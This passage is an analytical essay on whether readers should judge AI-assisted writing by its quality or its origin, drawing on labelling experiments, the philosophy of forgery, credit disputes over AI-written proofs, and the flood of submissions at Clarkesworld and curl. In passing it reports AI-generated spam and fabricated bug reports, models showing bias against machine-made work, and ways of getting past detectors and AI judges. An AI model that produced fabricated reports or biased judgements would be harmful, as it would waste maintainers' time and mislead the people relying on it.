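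In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, a post on a University of Kent blog, Cable argues that readers can trust AI-generated content only if a person is responsible for its quality and truth. She also notes that nobody automatically distrusts a politician for reading an elegant speech that someone else wrote, which is a good example for the merit view. This is presumably because the politician answers for the speech by delivering it. Cable's own post began as handwritten notes, which ChatGPT transcribed and helped her edit, and she names herself as the author. If readers only need somebody to answer for a text, they don't need to know who or what chose the words.

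That reply works for accountability, because an editor who puts her name to the article about the ward will take the blame if it is false. But someone still has to learn the facts by talking to the nurses. A reporter who interviewed them and had a model write up his notes would meet both requirements. Readers who rely on testimony therefore have good reason to ask where the claims came from, and much less reason to ask who wrote the sentences.

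### Effort as a sign of worth

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, accepts that AI is useful for research that involves huge amounts of data. But in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), he complains about people who don't bother to write their own newsletters, asking, "Why should I read it?"

Origin matters partly for fairness and partly for information. Before chatbots, 2,000 orderly words might take a writer an afternoon, and few people would spend an afternoon on something they thought worthless. Readers could treat the effort as a rough sign that the writer, at least, thought the piece was worthwhile. Now that anyone can produce 2,000 orderly words in a minute, a reader who cares about effort has to ask how the writer produced them.

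During an argument on an online forum, even a writer who wanted readers to judge AI-assisted posts on their merits conceded part of this. The writer admitted that the effort of writing had been something of a safeguard, because people had to spend their own time writing before they could waste their readers' time.

Supporters of the merit view can reply that readers benefit from the result, not the labour. A novel that took ten years to write can still be dull, and a doctor's two-line answer may be what a patient needs. Origin is also a poor guide to effort. Rogers put his essay through several rounds of restructuring and editing with AI tools, while many people write careless posts without AI.

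Readers do guess at effort from a label, though. For *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and analysed the responses of 254 Americans, who each read one. The story appeared under a human writer's name, under Claude's name, or with no name. People who thought a human had written it guessed that it took 148 minutes, those who saw Claude's name guessed 6, and those who saw no name guessed 75. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.) People who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.29. They may have enjoyed it more because they thought it took longer, or they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

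*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports a similar pattern from an experiment with 2,753 people. ChatGPT wrote all the stories, but half the readers believed that a participant in an earlier study had written them. The AI label lowered ratings of creativity and quality by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of effort by more than 1.2 points. When the researchers held perceived effort constant, the AI-labelled stories scored 0.15 to 0.38 points higher than the others. This fits Spero's argument better than a general dislike of machines, although readers may again have guessed the effort from how much they enjoyed the story.

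### When the text already contains the evidence

The forum argument had begun when the same writer developed, drafted and revised a post with a model's help, and the most popular comments were about the AI rather than the ideas. The writer accepted that readers might use signs of AI to decide what to skip. But the writer argued that once someone has read a post, it is prejudice to treat the same fault as more serious because a model was involved, just as it would be for a judge to demand less proof against a defendant from a group with a high crime rate.

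One reply compared an essay set in Comic Sans with a psychology paper by someone known to have fabricated data. Serious writers seldom use Comic Sans, so the font might lead a reader to expect a poor essay, but once she has read it, she can learn nothing more about its quality from the font. She should remain suspicious of the psychology paper even after reading it carefully, because invented data can look just like real data.

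In the language of probability, reading the essay "screens off" the font. Let Q be the quality of a text, T everything the reader has noticed in it, and O its origin. The text screens off the origin if

P(Q | T, O) = P(Q | T)

Learning the origin of a news article can change what a reader should think of its quality if she hasn't checked the quotations. Origin makes little difference for a limerick, since everything that makes it funny is on the page.

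The newspaper study described earlier, with false claims in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human, gives an idea of how much origin can matter. Suppose a reader does a quick check of her own that catches a share k of the faulty articles and never rejects a sound one. If a share e of the articles were faulty to begin with, the share of faulty ones among those that pass is

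e(1 − k) / (1 − ek)

| Share of faulty articles her check catches | Faulty articles among AI-labelled ones that pass | Faulty articles among human-labelled ones that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The AI-labelled articles remain riskier until her check is perfect, so a reader with five minutes to spare has good reason to spend them on those articles. Another participant pointed out that AI text rarely has the bad spelling and muddled sentences that used to warn readers off quickly, so the real difference may be larger.

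The same reasoning helps answer the writer's complaint that readers judge the same fault differently depending on whether a person or a model made it. An invented quotation suggests there may be others the reader hasn't found, and she can reasonably worry more about that if a model wrote the article. But she can see everything that is wrong with a clumsy paragraph, so it should count equally against a person and a model.

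The two sides also disagreed about how much harm a mistake does. One participant thought that wrongly ignoring a decent post does little harm and that courtroom standards don't belong on a forum. The writer was thinking of people with good ideas but only an hour to spare, or with poor English, who might decide not to post.

### Forgery and achievement

Philosophers of art have long asked why anyone should care about the origin of a picture that looks perfect. In the late 1930s, experts praised *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by the seventeenth-century painter Vermeer. Its reputation collapsed after the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it, even though it looked the same as before.

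In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), Alfred Lessing argued that being a forgery does not make a picture aesthetically worse. If Van Meegeren's fake Vermeer was beautiful before he confessed to painting it, it was still beautiful afterwards. Lessing thought it lacked originality, because Vermeer had found a new way to paint, while Van Meegeren copied a manner that anyone in the twentieth century could study in a museum.

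In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman argued that even if a viewer can't see any difference between an original and a copy today, knowing which is which gives her a reason to look for one, and she may learn to see it. His best example is Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers, which fooled experts while people still classed them with Vermeer's own paintings. Once people knew that someone else had painted the whole group, the forgeries became easy to tell apart from real Vermeers.

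Labels could help readers of AI text in the same way. Many people now recognise habits of chatbot prose that they would have missed in 2022. Goodman's argument gives readers a reason to look for a difference, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one. He also thought literature can't be forged in the way painting can, because any accurate copy of a novel is a genuine copy.

Denis Dutton's account, in "Artistic Crimes" (1979), applies more easily to writing. He argued that every work of art is in some sense a performance, the result of a person overcoming problems with the means available. Suppose a listener is amazed by how fast a pianist plays on a recording, then learns that an engineer sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the pianist didn't achieve the speed the listener admired. Dutton objected to forgeries because they misrepresent an achievement. A new poem by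 a model doesn't copy a particular poem, but a reader who admires how the poet solved a difficult rhyme is making the same mistake as the listener.

Defenders of the merit view can fairly reply that Dutton's complaint is about misrepresentation, so it doesn't apply to a poem openly credited to a model. It also doesn't apply to writing that nobody reads for the achievement, such as advice about tomato plants. And some AI-assisted work involves a real human achievement, such as choosing the one good draft in 200 and seeing how to fix it.

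Achievement doesn't fully explain how labels affect people's judgements, either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings labelled as human-created or AI-generated. They rated the AI-labelled paintings lower for novelty and meaning, as we would expect from Dutton's theory. But they also found those paintings less beautiful, and if Lessing was right, a label shouldn't affect a picture's beauty.

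### Foucault on what authors' names are for

The French philosopher Michel Foucault agreed with Barthes that readers can't simply look to an author for a text's meaning. But in "What Is an Author?" (1969) he asked why societies still attach names to texts. He answered that an author's name has a social use, which he called the author-function. People use the name to group texts, compare them, decide how much authority to give them, and hold somebody responsible for them. This use is partly rooted in punishment, since authorities who wanted to suppress a dangerous book needed to know who had written it.

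In *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, published on the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Danco (2026) points out that scholars invent authors when they don't know the real ones. They file some anonymous works under "Pseudo-Aristotle", and "Homer" may be a name for several poets. Danco thinks that people who post "100% AI" under someone's writing are doing much the same, treating "AI-generated" as a kind of author. Most of those he sees doing it work in technology and have nothing against AI, so he concludes that they want a way to sort what they read.

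Foucault also observed that different kinds of text have needed authors at different times. In the Middle Ages, by his account, readers accepted scientific and medical texts because they carried a name such as Hippocrates, while stories and poems circulated without one. This reversed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, as science came to depend on what others could check and readers began to ask who had written every poem. That division still matches much of the present dispute, since readers can believe a valid proof without knowing who wrote it but want to know who wrote a memoir.

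A supporter of the merit view could accept this history without changing their mind. Foucault described the practice without recommending it, and he ended by imagining a culture in which readers no longer cared who was speaking. The category can also be unfair even if it is useful. Danco ran Pangram on some of his own posts from 2019 and 2020, and several scored 70% to 75% AI. This is surprising given Pangram's record on old human text, but such a score would put a human writer in the wrong category. The category is crude even when it is right. Danco put "10%" in his essay's title because he had talked through some of the ideas with a model, though he typed every word himself.

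### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

In 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A computer can confirm that such a proof is valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for their committee of five outside experts was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. At first the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

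The committee also concluded that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". This doesn't affect the proof's correctness, which someone who knew nothing about its history could have checked. But they couldn't have learned from that check which ideas were new, who deserved recognition, or whose other papers might be worth reading next. The committee plans to review every claimed proof it takes on for both correctness and fair attribution.

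Mathematicians have made similar complaints about other results. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* praises an OpenAI paper that broke the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, a long-standing limit in the study of how densely spheres can be packed. But its writer thought the OpenAI paper should have made clearer which ideas came from Henry Cohn and his collaborators. The writer argues that the true value in mathematics usually lies in the ideas behind a breakthrough and in other people absorbing them.

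A larger dispute followed OpenAI's proof in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same problem using language models, including OpenAI's Codex. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the central worry is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* quotes a denial that Buckmaster's prompts could have influenced the system. Buckmaster gave much of the credit for his progress to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

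The merit view can answer part of this complaint by treating a missing citation as a fault in the paper, like a missing step. A human mathematician who failed to cite Cohn would have done the same wrong, so the complaint isn't specific to AI. But correcting the fault requires finding out where the ideas came from, which is a problem for the strong version of the view, in which origin never affects what a work is worth. The quality-first version allows the reviewer to ask about origin because she can give a reason for asking.

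### The same work under different labels

Unlike comparisons of a human story with an AI story, labelling experiments can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing, because everyone reads the same text and only the stated author changes.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports the largest set, 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI had written a poem or story lowered their ratings of it by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers repeatedly looked for conditions that would change the penalty. Asking people to judge coherence instead of artistry made no difference, and neither did having them first read an article describing AI's emotional abilities as impressive. Giving the AI a name and a gender made the penalty larger in one experiment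 but not in the two follow-ups.

ChatGPT wrote most of these texts, so readers might have been responding to weak writing that the label made them notice. To test this, Raj and colleagues gave each of 1,572 people one of five prize-winning short stories by human writers. The stories' appeal ratings fell by 0.39 points when readers believed that an AI had written them, and by the same amount when they believed that a person had written them with AI.

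*Know Your Author* found no reliable penalty for the AI label, but it may not conflict with these results. On a seven-point scale, stories averaged 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference of about 4%. With so few readers, the true effect could be anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2. Despite the small average difference, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those with a high opinion recommended it about equally under either name. About one person in seven couldn't identify the author afterwards, although the label had appeared right above a very short story.

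Models show the same bias towards supposedly human work that Rogers's friend found with the real Monet. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) compared how 556 people and 13 models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some judged the passages blind, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. The models' bias was stronger than the people's. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's work, and their bias was 25.8 percentage points.

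Labels can also affect what people believe. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a study from before modern chatbots in which people preferred news articles they thought a person had written, even though computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when nobody knew the source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises the wider research on warnings attached to disputed posts. Such warnings make people rate the posts as less accurate and make them less willing to share them, but the effects are modest and vary with the wording and with trust in whoever issued the warning. When only some posts carry a warning, people also find the rest more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

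That could be a serious problem for AI labels, because many AI-made items will never carry one. A reader who gets used to labels may start to treat an unlabelled picture as a photograph. These experiments measured credibility, accuracy and sharing, not persuasion. Someone may rate an article as less credible and still be persuaded by it.

The same paper describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and labelled some as AI-written. The label lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. One possible reason is that in a mixture, the label identifies hosts who didn't bother to write their own profiles when others did. If every host used AI, the label wouldn't distinguish between them.

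### Trust in people who disclose

Admitting to AI use changes what people think of the writer as well as the work. Schilke and Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments on disclosing AI use with more than 5,000 people, and trust fell in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

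Glessmer (2025) explains that the students had less trust in a teacher who had used AI than in one who had used a teaching assistant or given no explanation, so they weren't objecting merely to the professor passing the work to someone else. People also had less trust in a person who disclosed AI help than in an AI that did the same task alone. The researchers think that when someone hands part of a job to a machine, others are unsure what that person's role is.

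Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell, though by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. A supporter of the merit view can fairly object that using AI to proofread is almost no evidence of whether a person does good work.

The penalty was worse for people whom somebody else exposed, which gives them some reason to be honest. Suppose disclosure costs a writer an amount of trust d, exposure costs e, and the chance of exposure is p. A writer who cares only about trust does better to disclose if

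p > d / e

If the penalty for being caught hiding AI use is twice the penalty for disclosing it, people are better off hiding it whenever the chance of getting caught is below one half. Better detectors would raise that chance, and a smaller penalty for disclosure would lower the threshold.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In an experiment with written scenarios, and in a replication, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. This made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic, which lowered trust. If the loss of trust starts with unfamiliarity, it could shrink as AI use becomes normal at work. But people may still see AI as a shortcut even when everyone uses it.

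### Prejudice or preference

Someone who gives an AI-labelled story a lower mark may be making a reasonable guess about its quality, misjudging it out of prejudice, or expressing a preference for stories by people. A single rating isn't enough to tell which.

The least convincing explanation for most of the fiction results is that readers used the label to make a reasonable guess about quality. They had the whole text in front of them, so the label should have added little to what they could see of the craft. They also gave prize-winning stories lower ratings when these were labelled as AI-generated. Prejudice is therefore the more likely explanation where readers marked down the prose itself. But in every experiment where Raj and colleagues measured perceived authenticity, a fall in it accounted statistically for the lower ratings. A reader who calls a story authentic because a person meant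 what it says is right to stop calling it that when she learns that no person wrote it.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on the preference they express. All 654 participants read a description of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author, and then the first part of a story GPT-4 had written in his style. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. The story stopped just as a professor was about to answer a student who had used AI for an assignment. The researchers asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending. They drew a price at random and charged it only to readers who had offered at least that much, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer.

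Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But both groups spent about as long reading and offered almost exactly the same amount of money, about 18 cents, and the amounts of work they offered were within 2% of each other. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In that group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no significant difference to what they offered.

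This looks like evidence that people mostly don't act on their stated preference. The result is more striking because the comparison was with an acclaimed author, whose name alone might have raised the offers. Raj and colleagues found something similar in one of their experiments, which let 864 people give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample. The label had no detectable effect on whether they did, though in that experiment it didn't reliably lower the appeal ratings either.

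But wanting to know how a story ends is a narrow test of whether someone values human work. Only a few cents were at stake, the choice was private, and readers were already in the middle of the plot. Many people who would happily finish a chatbot's detective story would be hurt to learn that a chatbot had written their husband's wedding vows, even if they found no fault with the wording.

A better experiment would separate judgements of the work from choices about it. Readers would rate an unlabelled text, mark any faults they found, and make a real offer for a printed copy. They would then learn who or what had written it and could revise their rating, the faults they had marked, and their offer. Some would also see a reliable score from experts who had read it blind. The researchers would vary how many hours a person had spent on the text separately from whether AI had helped, because *Know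 Your Author* shows that readers otherwise take an AI label as a sign of almost no work.

| Result after readers learn that AI was involved | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the writing fall, but not among readers who saw the expert score | A guess about quality |
| Ratings fall and readers mark more faults, even with the expert score | Prejudice |
| Ratings stay the same but offers fall, however long a person worked on the text | A preference for human authorship |
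| Ratings stay the same and offers fall only if nobody spent much time on the text | A preference for effort |

The researchers should use more than one kind of text, such as a memoir, a short story and a guide to pruning roses. A reader who wants to hear from someone who lived through the events will probably offer less for the memoir after learning that AI wrote it, and about the same for the guide. If she also begins to find faults in the pruning advice that she hadn't noticed before, a preference for human experience can't explain the change.

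## Whether quality can be judged when machine output is cheap and plentiful

Judging a work by its quality requires reading it. A model can now produce a story or a bug report in about a minute for a few cents, but reading one properly takes as long as it always has. This is the main practical objection to judging work by quality, and it applies even to readers who don't mind who made a work.

Checking machine output can cost far more than producing it. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk by the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, includes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws, or about 9 cents per flaw. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, or about $36 per flaw.

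### An editor with 100 hours

A magazine editor who spends 20 minutes on each of 300 submissions needs 100 hours to read them all. If submissions rise tenfold, she needs 1,000 hours. The fiction magazine Diabolical Plots received 1,797 stories in July 2025 and accepted 25, as Steffen reports in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)*. Reading all 1,797 at 20 minutes each would take 599 hours.

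Suppose people wrote the original 300 stories, and 15 of them are good enough to publish. AI wrote the other 2,700, and 27 of those (1%) are just as good. The editor still has only 100 hours. She could read stories in full, in random order, until her time runs out. She could use a quality screen, spending one minute on each opening and then reading in full the stories that pass. Assume this screen keeps 80% of the good stories and 10% of the rest. Or she could use an origin screen, a detector that catches 97% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and read only the stories it doesn't flag.

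| Method | Hours needed to finish | Good human stories lost in 100 hours (of 15) | Good AI stories lost in 100 hours (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 1,000 | 13.5 | 24.3 |
| Quality screen | 160 | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Origin screen | 126 | 3.2 | 26.4 |

The quality screen does badly partly because it takes 50 hours before she has read any story in full. If she had time to finish, the screen would lose only 3 good human stories and about 5 good AI ones. The detector would then lose almost no good human stories but 26 good AI ones, and reading every story in full would lose none.

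With 100 hours, an editor who wants only human stories does much better with the detector. An editor who doesn't care who wrote the stories does slightly better with the quality screen, which loses about 27 good stories in total, compared with 30 for the detector. But if fewer than about one in 150 of the AI stories is good, she also does better with the detector, because it removes so many bad stories without taking up her time. A supporter of the merit view could therefore have a practical reason to screen by origin.

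She could also run the detector first and then spend a minute on each remaining story, which would take about 23 hours and still lose only about 3 of the good human stories.

All this assumes that the detector works. If senders disguised their stories with a humanizer and the detector caught only half of them, 1,647 stories would get through. In 100 hours she would then lose about 12 of the 15 good human stories, more than she would lose with the quality screen.

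### Polished writing as a sign of quality

An editor who screens a story for one minute can't judge its plot, so she has to go by the prose. This screen is less useful now that machines can easily produce good prose.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied this in research papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To estimate which ones a model had helped write, they compared the words in each abstract with human abstracts from before 2023 and with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, reversing its sign so that long sentences and long words raise the result:

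complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. An editor who had learned to trust dense, confident prose would now tend to pick the weaker AI-assisted papers.

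She would also have more papers to read. Compared with similar authors who hadn't adopted AI, adopters increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

These findings are associations, and authors who took up AI may have written more even without it. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. If reviewers recognised AI prose and marked papers down for it, as the admissions officers did with essays, part of the reversal would reflect suspicion of AI rather than weak research.

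Good English was never an entirely fair sign of good research, and editors presumably sometimes mistook one for the other. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output the most, by 43.0% to 89.3% depending on the site, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

Job applications have lost a similar signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short proposal and a price. They used a model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before chatbots, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether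 the worker would complete the job, so employers were right to care about it.

After chatbots spread, employers became much less willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by building a model of the market before chatbots and removing the information in the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost little, because a 5% fall in average wages roughly made up for the weaker hires. The simulation gave employers no new way to judge ability. A real employer might set applicants a short paid test, although somebody would have to mark it.

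### Clarkesworld's separate queue

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $120 to $2,640 per story. According to Willison, in *A Concerning Trend*, 38% of its submissions in one month of early 2023 were spam that got the senders banned. The editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions that February. In Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), he calls detectors unreliable and rejects a submission fee because it would exclude too many legitimate authors.

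Clarke's *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) and his earlier posts describe how the magazine has screened submissions since it reopened in March 2023. His own software moves suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, so his first readers can focus on the rest. He bans an author only if he is certain the story was AI-generated. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and watches what the author sends next. When he thinks the software was wrong, he returns the story to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these stories. For an honest writer, this adds a delay of between a few hours and a couple of weeks.

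Clarke calls the queue a pressure valve and says it isn't meant to save time. It has given him a good deal more work, but it lets an uncertain detector be useful, because a flag only determines who reads the story next.

Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That is about 130 more per month than in 2024, and a similar rise in suspicious stories accounts for roughly the whole increase. Clarke says none of the suspicious stories stood a chance of reaching the second round, which 179 stories (1.21%) reached.

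This isn't a fair test of their quality, because he knew they were suspicious when he read them and the magazine forbids any AI help. He tells people who want him to judge the work on its merits that AI writing is nowhere near good enough, and that the magazine doesn't want it anyway, just as it doesn't want mysteries or romances.

Clarke's first answer may be getting weaker. In October 2026, Lesley Conner, who edits another fiction magazine, Apex Magazine, wrote in its *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that the magazine had published an AI story by mistake. Several other publishers had recently admitted doing the same or nearly doing so. Editors who wanted good fiction had chosen those stories. These cases don't weaken Clarke's second answer, because it doesn't depend on quality.

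arXiv chose to restrict certain types of paper. In 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers until a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. A model can write either kind without running a single experiment, which makes them easy to mass-produce. The rule needs no detector and treats all authors alike. But it passes the reading on to journals instead of reducing it, and authors of careful surveys now have to wait.

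### Better reports and more work at curl

AI-written submissions to curl got much better in 2026, but the project became more overloaded. curl is free software that moves data across the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2019 the project began offering rewards for reports of security flaws, through which it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg's slides describe a typical AI report, in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist and the crash never happened.

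Asking about origin didn't help for long. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form. The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. He also banned submitters who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day.

The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Reports fell at first, but by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI. Yet according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15% to 16% were now confirmed vulnerabilities, and many more than before described ordinary bugs. In 2025, 100 reports would include fewer than five real vulnerabilities. In the time it had taken to receive those 100, curl was now receiving about 200, including 30 real vulnerabilities.

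Ending the rewards probably doesn't explain the improvement, because maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely cause.

Disproving a made-up vulnerability report wastes time, and a real one requires a fix, an investigation of when the flaw appeared and a public advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on these reports and might have to cut his hours for his health. Curl refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. In the October 24, 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that the project was getting about ten a day.

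Neither an origin screen nor a quality screen would solve this. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI, so an origin screen would reject them all, including the real vulnerabilities. A quality screen would pass most of them, because they are "typically accurate and correct". Stenberg applies the merit view in practice by refusing to ignore a real flaw just because of how somebody found it. But he can do this only while the maintainers can keep up with the reports.

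The project's latest response, in force since 26 October, is to require people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before a fix is released.

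### Using machines as judges

Perhaps AI can make submissions easier to review as well as easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest AI "reviewer agents" that would check a paper's methods and claims. The automated scale in the admissions study, which the researchers tuned to officers' ratings, suggests that software can match human ratings to some extent.

curl recently had the chance to check a machine's judgement item by item. In November 2026 OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important free software for security flaws, sent the project a list of 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't even bugs. The last was the wrong way round, and its suggested patch would have created the very flaw it warned about.

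So 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real fault, but only five were as serious as the scanner's label implied. The line between serious and minor faults is partly a matter of policy, since Stenberg has said he aims to turn down more reports of flaws that don't hurt any user. Human reporters struggle with the same distinction, he says. But the scanner was still much better at finding faults than at judging how much they mattered. A fiction editor needs the second skill more, because a story with a dozen clumsy sentences can still be the best one she reads all month.

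AI judges may also be biased. The models that marked work down when they thought a machine had made it could be given the work without a label, but they would still have any preference they hold for a particular style. They might, for instance, favor the style that post-training gives chatbots. A magazine that relied on such a judge could end up publishing very similar stories.

People who send work can also take advantage of a judge's mistakes. Suppose an AI judge wrongly passes 5% of bad stories, and its mistakes are independent of one another. Someone who sends n bad stories will get at least one past it with probability

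1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64% for 20 stories and over 99% for 100. Stories from one model share many faults, so the real figures would probably be lower. But if the judge is a public chatbot, the sender can try all 100 on it at home and submit only the one it likes best. A limit on submissions wouldn't stop that.

Measuring slop, meaning low-effort AI content produced in bulk, is difficult for similar reasons. Software maintainers can do it because they eventually find out whether a report was true. The share of reports to curl that were confirmed shows roughly when the slop arrived and when it went away. A magazine has no such test. Clarke can count the stories he suspects were written with AI, but that count leaves out the dull stories that people write unaided. A reader can tell that a page is bad, but she has to guess how much effort went into it and how many others like it the sender produced.

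### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the judging. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that software can check every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean eases a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result she relies on. If Lean accepts a proof, she can rely on the proof's logic whether a professor or a chatbot wrote it.

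Peer-reviewed journals are already accepting AI-generated proofs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the startup Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof. A separate program then checks the proof, and mathematicians add an explanation for human readers.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Checking the remaining nearly 400 by hand would take one mathematician more than seven years at a rate of one a week. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A tired referee can easily miss a wrong sign, but the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones.

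Lean still leaves some work for people. An author can use the command "sorry" to make Lean accept a step without proof, though readers can search the code for it. A harder problem, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, is that Lean checks only the statement written in its own language, so a person has to decide whether that statement is really the theorem named in the title. The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had this difficulty. Reading a statement usually takes much less time than reading the whole proof, so Lean still saves a lot of time. But someone also has to decide, without Lean's help, which of 722 results are worth learning about.

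Bug reports have a weaker equivalent in the reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Many reports now include one, so a maintainer can run it instead of trusting the report. A reproducer proves that the fault exists but not that the fault endangers anyone. A news article can link to documents and recordings that let readers check some of its claims. An editor has to read a short story to judge it, because there is nothing to run.

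### Fees, limits and reputation

An editor can also try to reduce the number of submissions without asking who made them or whether they are good. One way is to charge for each. A sender who cares only about money gains on average from submitting if

pR > F + c

where p is the chance of acceptance, R is the payment, F is the fee and c is the cost of producing the work. AI has brought c close to zero, and a fee puts some of the cost back. At Clarkesworld's rates a 4,000-word story earns $480. A spammer with one chance in 10,000 can expect about 5 cents per story, so even a $1 fee should stop him.

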